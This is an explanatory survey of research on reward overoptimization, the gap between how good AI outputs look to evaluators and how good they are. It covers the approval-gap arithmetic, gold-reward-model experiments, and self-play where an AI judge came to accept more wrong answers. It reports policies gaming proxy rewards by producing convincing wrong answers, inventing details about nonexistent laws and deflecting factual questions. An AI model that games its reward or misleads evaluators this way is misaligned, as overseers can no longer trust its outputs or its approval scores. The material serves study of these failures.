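# Measuring the gap between how good AI outputs look to evaluators and how good they are after training

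## What is measured, and why ratings alone cannot show it

The perceived-actual gap is the difference between how good an AI system's outputs look to human or automated evaluators and how good they are by an independent standard. It matters most for language models because developers train them partly on evaluators' approval, which rewards outputs that look good even when they are not. If an evaluator accepts a wrong answer, it is recorded as a success, and the mistake can't be detected from the ratings alone. Researchers therefore also score the same outputs against a standard the evaluator does not see, such as an answer key, and compare the two scores.

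### Training on approval

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, it starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. This model is the policy, the thing that training will change. Raters look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to those choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small added component that gives each output a single number, *r*, and the fit assumes that a rater prefers output *i* to output *j* with probability

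$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

This formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. It does not account for whether either output is correct. Lambert points out that the chosen output is often just the better of the two. Both may be wrong, and the reward model still learns from that choice as it does from any other.

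The next step is to optimize against the scores. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the better-than-expected ones more likely while limiting how much each update can change the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. Best-of-*n* draws *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. In any of these methods, another language model, called an AI judge, can replace the human rater.

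### True quality, ratings and the proxy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three things that "reward" can refer to: true quality, which is what the developer wants; the ratings that evaluators give; and the proxy reward, an automatic substitute for the ratings that is easy to compute during training. In the paper's programming experiment, a program was truly correct if it passed all the benchmark's unit tests (small automatic checks of what a program does with a given input), an average of 34 per problem. The ratings came from student programmers who had ten minutes per program. The proxy reward was whether the program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

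A policy can exploit a flaw that exists only in the proxy. Lambert gives the example of a model that repeats rare words because the reward model happens to score them highly. Wen and colleagues consider this case less harmful because anyone who reads the output will reject it. A flaw that the proxy has inherited from the raters is more serious. If raters are easily swayed by confident argument, the reward model learns to score it highly, the policy learns to produce it, and the same raters approve of the result. This second case is also harder to bring about, since the policy trains only on the proxy and what it learns to exploit there must also work on people.

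Testing on fresh prompts, the usual precaution in machine learning, does not catch overoptimization. It catches overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy earns more reward on new prompts too, but that reward is an imperfect measure of how good the outputs are.

### The gap as arithmetic

Suppose the evaluator either accepts or rejects each output. Accuracy, *a*, is the share of outputs that are correct by the truth standard. The true positive rate, *T*, is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator accepts, and the false positive rate, *F*, is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts. Discrimination is *T* − *F*. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one who tosses a coin or accepts everything.

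A fraction *a* of the outputs are correct, and the evaluator accepts *T* of those; a fraction 1 − *a* are wrong, and the evaluator accepts *F* of those. The approval rate is the sum:

$$\text{approval} = aT + (1-a)F$$

Subtracting accuracy gives the perceived-actual gap:

$$\text{gap} = aT + (1-a)F - a = (1-a)F - a(1-T)$$

Here (1 − *a*)*F* is the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted, and *a*(1 − *T*) is the share that are correct but rejected. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses the same identity for AI judges. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), on training models for mathematical reasoning, uses the special case of a checker that never rejects a correct answer, so *T* = 1 and only (1 − *a*)*F* remains.

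The two kinds of error move the gap in opposite directions, so a gap of zero does not prove that the evaluator is good. If half the outputs are correct, *T* is 0.6 and *F* is 0.4, then the approval rate is 50% and the gap is zero, although the evaluator has misjudged 40 outputs in every 100. This is a reason to report the false positive rate or discrimination alongside the gap. Zhou emphasizes that the gap also has a ceiling. Because *F* cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*. An evaluator can therefore overrate a policy that is right 90% of the time by at most ten percentage points.

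If 50 of 100 answers are right, with *T* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.4, the evaluator accepts 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so approval is 60%. If *F* rises to 0.6 after training and nothing else changes, the evaluator accepts the same 40 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Approval rises ten points to 70%, although the number of right answers is still 50.

Other changes would have produced the same 70%:

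| What happened | Right answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 40 | 20 | 60% | +10 |
| Wrong answers became more convincing | 50 | 40 | 30 | 70% | +20 |
| Answers became more accurate | 75 | 60 | 10 | 70% | −5 |
| Evaluator became more lenient | 50 | 45 | 25 | 70% | +20 |

Someone who has only the approval rate has one number and three unknowns, and cannot tell these cases apart. Collecting more ratings of the same kind makes the 70% more precise without saying which row it belongs to. Knowing *T* and *F* from before training does not rescue the situation either, because a developer who assumed that the old rates still held would work back from 70% approval to 75% accuracy, when the truth might be 50%. (The more lenient evaluator in the bottom row still tells right from wrong as well as before,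 a distinction that signal detection theory was built to handle.)

The arithmetic also shows why a weak evaluator makes a poor training target. Approval can be rewritten as *F* + *a*(*T* − *F*). When discrimination (*T* − *F*) is 0.4, raising approval by ten points through accuracy alone requires a 25-point gain in accuracy. In the example, a 20-point rise in the false positive rate raises approval by the same ten points and earns the same reward.

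This can happen in an actual training run. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a model on an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions, without giving the evaluator the correct results. Accuracy improved at first, then levelled off. When training continued far past that point, the reward kept rising while accuracy dropped sharply, because the model had learned to produce incorrect solutions that got a "Yes" from the evaluator. Someone looking only at the reward curve would have thought the model was still improving. Giving the evaluator correct answers for as few as 1% of prompts prevented the drop in accuracy.

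Accepted answers can also become less trustworthy even when the evaluator stays the same. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is (1 − *a*)*F* divided by the approval rate, and it grows as accuracy falls. For *Mining or Synthesis?*, human experts rechecked solutions that a practical checker had passed. They found that 28% of the passed solutions were wrong on problems where it took two attempts to get both a pass and a fail, and 49% were wrong where it took five to eight. Any procedure that samples until an output passes has this problem on hard questions, and its pass rate does not reveal it.

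### What an experiment needs

To measure the gap and identify its cause, an experiment needs a ground-truth measure of quality hidden from the evaluator, the same evaluation before and after training, and a comparison that shows whether the training signal caused the change.

An evaluator who could see the answer key would be hard to fool, and a key used in training would become another target to optimize. Zhou never includes the correct answer in a prompt to the policy or the judge, and never uses it as a reward. In *RLHS*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a shopping assistant can see a table of product features that the customer cannot, so the customer has to rely on what the assistant says, and the researchers can work out afterwards how good the purchase was. Many tasks have no answer key, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated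 one large reward model, the gold reward model, as the truth and trained smaller ones on its preferences. All of these standards are stand-ins for actual quality. Answer keys and unit tests contain errors, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests the automatic checkers used in training, concedes that its own strict checker is a practical substitute for correctness and not proof of it.

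A gap measured only after training may have existed before it, so the evaluation has to run on the policy from both before and after training, with the same questions, time limits and acceptance rule. Wen and colleagues drew 250 questions for each task and collected ratings of outputs from before and after training. They did not tell raters which model wrote each output, and no rater saw the same question twice. If the evaluator is a model that training might change, it has to stay fixed. Zhou freezes the original judge to test whether the policy's wrong answers have become more convincing.

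The false positive rate, *F*, can still mislead. Suppose 25 of 50 wrong answers are crude and 25 are subtle, and the evaluator accepts 20% of the crude ones and 60% of the subtle ones. Overall *F* is 0.4. If training corrects every crude error and leaves the subtle ones alone, *F* rises to 0.6, even though the policy is clearly better and its remaining wrong answers are no more convincing than before. Wen and colleagues guard against this by calculating the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the policy got wrong.

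A wider gap after training doesn't by itself show that the evaluator's reward caused it. Training also changes length, format and fluency, and wrong answers might become more persuasive whatever the reward. The cleanest check is to train a second policy on the truth standard instead of the evaluator's approval, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Wen and colleagues include this comparison, as does Zhou. If the gap widens only under the evaluator's reward, that reward is the likely cause. Best-of-*n* has a built-in comparison because the policy stays the same and only the amount of selection varies.

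Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, instead reward correct answers and test whether people with little time can still check the solutions. Another design is to train models to change people's minds and then check the models' factual claims. Some of these studies measure a gap between scores rather than between two rates, and the scores must be on a common scale before one can subtract them. Liang and colleagues convert satisfaction ratings to a scale from −1 to 1, to match their measure of utility, while Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average score to zero on every reward model.

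| Design | Evaluator | Truth standard | What was optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Proxy reward model | Larger gold reward model | Proxy reward, by PPO or best-of-*n* |
| Zhou | AI judge, in the main experiment the policy's own model | Exact match with a hidden answer key | The judge's verdict, by DPO |
| Wen and colleagues | People with 3 to 10 minutes per output | Answer key for reading questions, full unit tests for programs | Automatic imitations of human ratings, by PPO |
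| Kirchner and colleagues | People under time pressure | Known answers to school math problems | Correctness of the final answer, by reinforcement learning |
| Liang and colleagues | Simulated customer, plus a study with people | Value of the purchase, from a product table the customer cannot see | Satisfaction straight after the conversation, by PPO or DPO |
| Persuasion training | People in conversation with the model | Fact-checks of the model's claims | Persuasiveness |

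## Using one reward model as the truth and another as the training target

Finding the point where more optimization stops helping takes many measurements, which are expensive when humans provide the ratings. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a gold reward model instead of human raters, so they could compare its scores with those of the optimized proxy model at as many points as they liked. In their runs, quality as measured by the gold model rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with newer models and found that quality leveled off instead of falling, although around half of the apparent improvement still did not reflect a real gain in quality.

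### One set of outputs, two reward models

OpenAI had built the 6-billion-parameter gold model earlier to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Gao and colleagues started from GPT-3 models that they had fine-tuned on human-written answers. In most experiments the policy had 1.2 billion parameters. It generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, the gold model scored both, and the answer with the higher score always counted as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. Making the proxies smaller than the gold model mimics the way an ordinary reward model simplifies human preferences.

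They then optimized the policy against one proxy at a time, by PPO or best-of-*n*, and scored the outputs with both the proxy and the gold model. The gold scores never entered the optimization directly. They also set the starting policy's average score to zero, scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, and recalibrated the proxies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows why the zero point matters, using a proxy that equals the true score plus a constant. The gap between the two scores is never zero, but the proxy ranks every output correctly and optimizing it does no harm.

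One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred draws, it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Adding draws never lowers the winning proxy score, but the gold score for a single question can rise or fall, so the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

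### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Gao and colleagues plotted both scores against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For a given prompt, let π(*y*) be the probability that the optimized policy gives answer *y*, and π₀(*y*) the probability that the starting policy gives it. The KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

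averaged over prompts. It is the average, over answers from the optimized policy, of how much likelier those answers have become on a logarithmic scale. It is zero only when the two policies are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If the starting policy splits evenly between two answers and the optimized one gives the first answer 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The log-ratios of successive words add up, so a policy that writes long answers can end up hundreds of nats away.

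For best-of-*n* the divergence follows from *n* alone. Rank all the answers the policy might give by proxy score, and let *u* be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere, so its density is 1 throughout. The best of *n* draws has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is therefore

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

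The formula gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats for picking the best of 1,000 answers, and only about 10 for the best of 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. For instance, if a policy always gives the same answer, the divergence is zero however many answers are drawn.

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes, so Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, *d*. Gains should also grow with *d* for a statistical reason. If the gold scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of *n* answers scores about σ√(2 log *n*) above the average, and the KL divergence is roughly log *n*. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, under this assumption, a policy within *K* nats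 of the starting policy can gain at most σ√(2*K*). Even a perfect proxy would therefore produce a roughly straight line when gains are plotted against *d*.

### The two curves and their peaks

The average gold score *R* bent away from that line. For best-of-*n*, the curve that fitted was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

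The coefficients α and β are positive and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. This effect grows with *d* under best-of-*n* but only with the logarithm of *d* under reinforcement learning.

The peak is where the slope is zero. The slope is α − 2β*d* for best-of-*n* and α − β log *d* − β for reinforcement learning, where the final −β comes from differentiating the logarithm.

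| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score peaks at *d* = | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score back to zero at *d* = | α/β | exp(α/β) |

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score. It is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Gao and colleagues show their fitted coefficients only in plots, so the numbers here are illustrative. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws. The gold score there is 1.25 standard deviations above the start, and at 60,000 draws it is still about 1.16. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = exp(2) ≈ 7.4, or 55 nats, with a gold score of 1.48. The score falls back to its starting value at about 400 nats. Because this peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, small improvements in the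 proxy move it much further out. If β drops by a tenth, to 0.18, the peak moves to 106 nats and the gold score there rises to 1.86.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve from data up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted results up to 60,000. The form for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at *d* = 0, so it cannot be right near the start, but Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and two related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the truth standard. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their data well, but a plain quadratic in *d* did about as well, so there is more evidence for the rise and fall than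 for the logarithm in the formula.

### What moved the curves

Larger proxies allowed more optimization before quality fell. With best-of-*n*, the coefficients α and β both changed smoothly with proxy size. With reinforcement learning, the same α fit all proxy sizes, and β fell as the proxy grew.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Going over the same comparisons four times did nothing. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached grew roughly in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. This is slow growth, since a 500-fold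 increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log *M*) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted almost as well, but *M* and √*M* fitted far worse.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy more. It started out better and improved less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They caution that neither policy was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for policies that are.

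PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to get the same effect, so the same number of nats on the horizontal axis does not mean the same amount of optimization for both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO's gold score peaked higher.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain why quality falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because optimization produces outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better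 in the training data, the proxy learns to score length highly, and keeps doing so for answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

Fresh data should limit this. If developers split training into *k* rounds, each covering a distance of *d*/*k* with a new proxy, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a total of *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*), which is β*d* log *k* more than a single round. This prediction from the fitted curve assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

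They tested a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. At a given distance from that point, the penalty allowed a higher proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between them. The policy followed the same gold score curve but stopped earlier, so the penalty's effect on the gold score was like ending training sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

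The gold labels were also more consistent than human ones. A gold model's labels never contradict each other, while human annotators typically agree with each other on only 60% to 75% of comparisons. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), Coste, Anwar and colleagues therefore deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons. They used open models throughout: a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. The curves resembled those of Gao and colleagues. With up to 12,500 draws, the fall in gold score under best-of-*n* was hard to see with clean labels but clear with noisy ones, so experiments with clean labels probably understate how soon real reward models fail.

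Coste and colleagues also found that a KL penalty alone could prevent the fall under PPO, but only with a weight of 0.2, which lowered final quality considerably. When they trained five proxies and used the lowest score as the reward, a weight of 0.01 prevented the fall with no notable loss of quality.

### A plateau where the earlier study saw a fall

Wang and colleagues built policies and proxies from three families of small open models: Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 (about 1 billion each). Their gold score is the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, whose scores agree closely. They trained all the proxies on one pool of comparisons, drawn equally from the three families.

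After training on 20,000 comparisons each, the Qwen proxy predicted gold preferences correctly 87% of the time, the Llama proxy 80%, and the OLMo proxy 79%. A policy might exploit a less accurate proxy more just because that proxy makes more mistakes, so Wang and colleagues trained a second Qwen proxy on only 3,000 comparisons, which made it about as accurate as the other two. For reinforcement learning, they used a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy that were both 79.8% accurate. They paired each proxy with a Qwen policy and a Llama policy and trained each of the four combinations three times, for 600 steps each time. They used OLMo only in the best-of-*n* experiments.

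To summarize each run they define a capture index. Let Δ*z*ₚ be the rise in the proxy score since the start and Δ*z*_g the rise in the gold score, both in standard deviations of the same reference outputs. Then

$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}$$

If the proxy score rises by 2 and the gold score by 1.2, the gap widens by 0.8 and the index is 0.4, meaning that 40% of the proxy gain is not matched by a gain in the gold score. An index of 0 means that the gold score rose as much as the proxy score, 1 means that it did not change, and anything above 1 means that it fell. Wang and colleagues compute the index only once the proxy score has risen by at least 0.25, because the ratio is unstable for smaller gains.

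At the end of training, the index was between 0.41 and 0.66. In the first run of the Qwen policy against the Qwen proxy, it was only 0.07 at step 50 and reached 0.39 by step 600. The gold score in that run leveled off around step 370 while the proxy score kept rising. Because the index is cumulative, it understates the problem late in training, when nearly all of the proxy gain came without a matching gain in the gold score. Across the runs, the gold score ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

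The noise argument gives a rough benchmark of 0.29 for these figures. If noise were the only problem, the index would equal 1 minus the correlation between proxy and gold scores, which was about 0.71 for both proxies. Best-of-*n* came close to the benchmark, with indices of 0.24 to 0.37 at 4 nats. Reinforcement learning ended well above it, as expected if the policies had exploited errors in the proxies other than noise.

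The policy could have improved further than it did under the Qwen proxy. In two more runs, Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen policy directly on the gold score, which ended at 2.24 standard deviations above the reference average, compared with 1.67 under the proxy. Two AI judges from an unrelated family preferred the gold-trained policy's answers to the starting policy's 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the proxy-trained policy. That rate was 71% when training used the gold score on a random 20% of answers, with a penalty for reward that the gold score didn't support. It stayed at 67% when training used the gold score on only 2% of answers, with a penalty ten times as large.

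Training the proxy on more data made a large difference, as it had for Gao and colleagues. With 64 draws per prompt, the average index fell from 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000. Whether the policy and proxy came from the same family mattered much less. Proxies scored answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high before optimization, and optimization did not increase this error.

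### What the policies learned to do

To find out what the proxies had rewarded, Wang and colleagues asked the policies two sets of about 300 questions before and after reinforcement learning. One set contained factual questions with known answers. The other contained questions about things that do not exist, such as the provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014", where the honest response is to admit being unable to verify the item. A separate language model labelled the responses.

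| Policy | Proxy | Capture index | Factual questions: correct | Factual questions: no answer | Nonexistent things: invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | Before training | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 2% | 98% | 30% |

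Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent things 97% to 100% of the time. The starting policies already did so 83% and 95% of the time, so training mostly strengthened an existing behavior. Training against the Llama proxy changed behavior more. The resulting policies left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

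The proxies' scores help to explain the difference. Neither proxy distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Responses that adopted a wrong answer suggested by the user got about the same proxy scores as responses that did not, though their gold scores were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. On the starting policies' outputs, the Qwen proxy scored invented details above honest uncertainty by 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations. The Llama proxy did not favour invention on the Qwen policy's outputs, and after training it scored that policy's inventions below its honest responses. The scores do not fully explain the results, however. On the Llama policy's outputs, the Llama proxy initially favoured invention by 0.56 standard deviations, yet that policy ended up inventing far less than before, presumably because deflecting scored even higher.

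Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion did not become more common in any combination, even though the proxies heavily overrated it relative to the gold score. The proxies failed to penalize it but did not reward it either, so training did not push the policy toward it. Predicting what a policy will learn therefore requires knowing which errors the proxy scores above the honest alternative, as well as which ones it fails to penalize.

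When Wang and colleagues stripped the formatting from the Qwen policy's answers and rescored them, 35% of the unbacked gain under the Qwen proxy disappeared. Under the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4%. The Qwen policy's answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens (words or pieces of words) with this proxy, and length was associated with about 30% of the unbacked gain, though this figure is only correlational.

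The gold score also did not reflect a drop in accuracy on the factual questions. In all four combinations, the average gold score was higher after training than before, but the share of correct answers was lower. For the Llama policy trained against the Llama proxy, that share fell from 35% to 2%. The gold score came from general prompts that rarely resemble these questions. Someone who saw only the plateau in the gold score would have concluded that the extra training was wasteful but harmless.

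### The KL penalty as an explanation

Wang and colleagues credit the plateau to the KL penalty. Training maximized the proxy score minus λ times the KL divergence, with λ = 0.005. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the policy that maximizes such a sum has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where *r*(*y*) is the proxy score. The starting policy's probabilities remain in the formula, so the optimum lies at a limited distance from the start. Beyond it, a higher proxy score no longer pays for the extra divergence. Gao and colleagues ran PPO without a penalty in their main experiments, so nothing of this kind stopped their policies from moving past the peak and down the other side. Their own finding that a penalty works like early stopping fits this account.

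The evidence for it is suggestive. In one exploratory run with a weaker penalty, λ = 0.001, the gold score ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak. In single runs with stronger penalties of 0.01 and 0.05, the drop was at most 0.007. But drops at the standard setting, λ = 0.005, reached 0.10, so a drop of 0.067 can occur without weakening the penalty. The standard penalty was also fairly weak. It subtracts only half a standard deviation of reward at a distance of 100 nats, and the policies finished 112 to 261 nats from their starting point with their proxy scores still rising.

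A plateau can also be the top of a curve that later falls. With the illustrative coefficients used earlier for reinforcement learning, a policy trained to twice the KL divergence at which quality peaks loses only 0.11 of its 1.48 gain, about as much as the largest drop that Wang and colleagues saw. Longer runs, or runs with no penalty, would show whether quality eventually falls in their setting too.

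How widely the result applies depends on how common the penalty is. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use one as of 2026. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some large-scale training of reasoning models with rule-based rewards omits it. The paper adds that a penalty limits the damage a bad proxy can do but does not improve the proxy.

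A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee a small loss. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers proxies with heavy-tailed errors, which enormously overrate a few very rare outputs. A policy can occasionally produce such an output and otherwise behave exactly as it did before training. Its average proxy score is huge and its KL divergence is close to zero, but its real quality has not improved. The paper concedes that training is more likely to move the policy far from its starting point than to find this solution, and that capping the reward rules it out.

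### What a gold model cannot stand in for

These experiments show that optimization can fool a small reward model, as judged by a larger one. Because no person reads the outputs and accepts or rejects them, the experiments cannot measure human approval or false positive rates, or show whether people would be fooled. For example, a person might or might not believe an invented law that the Qwen proxy scored highly.

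The gold model is also a model of human preferences, so in Wen and colleagues' distinction it is closer to the ratings than to the truth. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Their set-up captures the mismatch between a proxy and its labels, but not between the labels and what people want. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters approved of this behavior, so a gold model trained on their choices would also have given it a high score.

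Two stand-ins for true quality can rank policies differently. When Wang and colleagues used the lower of two proxies' scores as the reward, the final gold score rose from 1.67 to 1.78, but the AI judges preferred the new policy's answers to the starting policy's 61% of the time, down from 67%.

Adding label noise does not make up for the lack of human raters. Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of their comparisons, and in some of Aouad and colleagues' experiments a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. Errors like these tend to average out with more data, but a bias that most raters share, such as a preference for confident arguments, passes from the gold model to the proxy. When training exploits that bias, both scores rise together and the measured gap stays at zero.

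## Checking AI judges against a hidden answer key

A gold reward model can share the biases of the raters it imitates. School arithmetic problems avoid this weakness because each has one correct number, which a simple program can check. Zhou used such problems to test self-play, in which a language model answers questions, judges its own answers and trains on those judgments. Methods of this kind, such as the one in *RLSR* (2025), are meant to train models without answer keys. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge's approval rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8% while accuracy stayed near 20%.

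### The training loop and the audit

The policy was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and the questions were grade-school math word problems from GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. It then acted as the judge, reading the question and one answer at a time, without a reference answer, and giving a score between 0 and 1. It accepted answers that scored 0.5 or more. When it accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, the two formed a preference pair, and DPO trained the policy toward the accepted answer. Each run had two rounds. Only the audit used the answer key, and it covered 1,319 test questions that were not in the training data.

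The policy had to answer in JSON, a rigid data format, with its reasoning mode switched off. Zhou chose this format to keep accuracy low and leave plenty of room for errors. The same model solved 93% of these problems when it could work them out properly.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Accuracy | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Gap (points) | 50.7 | 73.5 |
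| False positive rate | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| True positive rate | 0.964 | 0.965 |

Each true positive rate here is the sum of the false positive rate and the discrimination figure that Zhou reports. The other figures can be checked with the gap identity. Before training, approval should be 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, which is exactly the reported rate. After training, it should be 0.202 × 0.965 + 0.798 × 0.906 = 0.918, two percentage points below the reported 0.938. The figures are still consistent, because 0.938 is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.016, while the false positive rate comes from the most conservative of the three.

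The gap was already 51 points before any training, so self-play added 23 of the final 74 points. The judge accepted correct answers at the same rate throughout, and the whole rise in approval came from wrong answers. Out of every 100 outputs, 51 were wrong but accepted before training, compared with 72 after.

### Ruling out a more lenient judge

When one model both answers and judges, approval can rise because training has made the judge more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how this can end with the judge approving every answer. In its experiment, naively training a shared model lowered the score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, by about 19 points over 400 steps.

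Zhou therefore had the untrained judge score the policy's answers from before and after training, on a fixed sample of 128 questions. Its false positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 with the 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.44 to 0.93 with an 8-billion-parameter one, and from 0.60 to 0.89 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The judge was the same each time and the number of wrong answers barely changed, so the wrong answers must have become more convincing. After training, the accepted wrong answers were tidy solutions with bad arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than before, so length does not explain the increase.

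Zhou also ran an oracle control, which kept the data and the algorithm but rewarded an exact match with the answer key instead of the judge's approval. The gap moved by less than one point across three runs, and accuracy rose by three points. Training on the judge's verdicts raised approval by 14 points and left accuracy flat. This contrast ties the inflation to the judge's reward. Even perfect feedback raised accuracy by only three points in this short training, so the flat accuracy is weak evidence against the judge's reward, and the rise in accepted errors is stronger evidence.

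### Other judges, and panels of judges

The policy might have learned quirks peculiar to its own judge. Zhou had other models score the same answers, without retraining anything:

| Judge | False positive rate, before → after | Discrimination, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 0.651 → 0.906 | 0.313 → 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 → 0.833 | 0.360 → 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 → 0.766 | 0.377 → 0.165 |
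| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 → 0.918 | 0.207 → 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.568 | 0.270 → 0.082 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, unanimous | 0.438 → 0.552 | 0.311 → 0.086 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training. Llama's false positive rate rose by only nine points, but its discrimination fell almost as low as the others'. It accepted an implied 75% of correct answers before training and 65% after, so more than half of its decline came from rejecting more correct answers. "More convincing" therefore fits the results for the Qwen and Gemma judges better than those for Llama.

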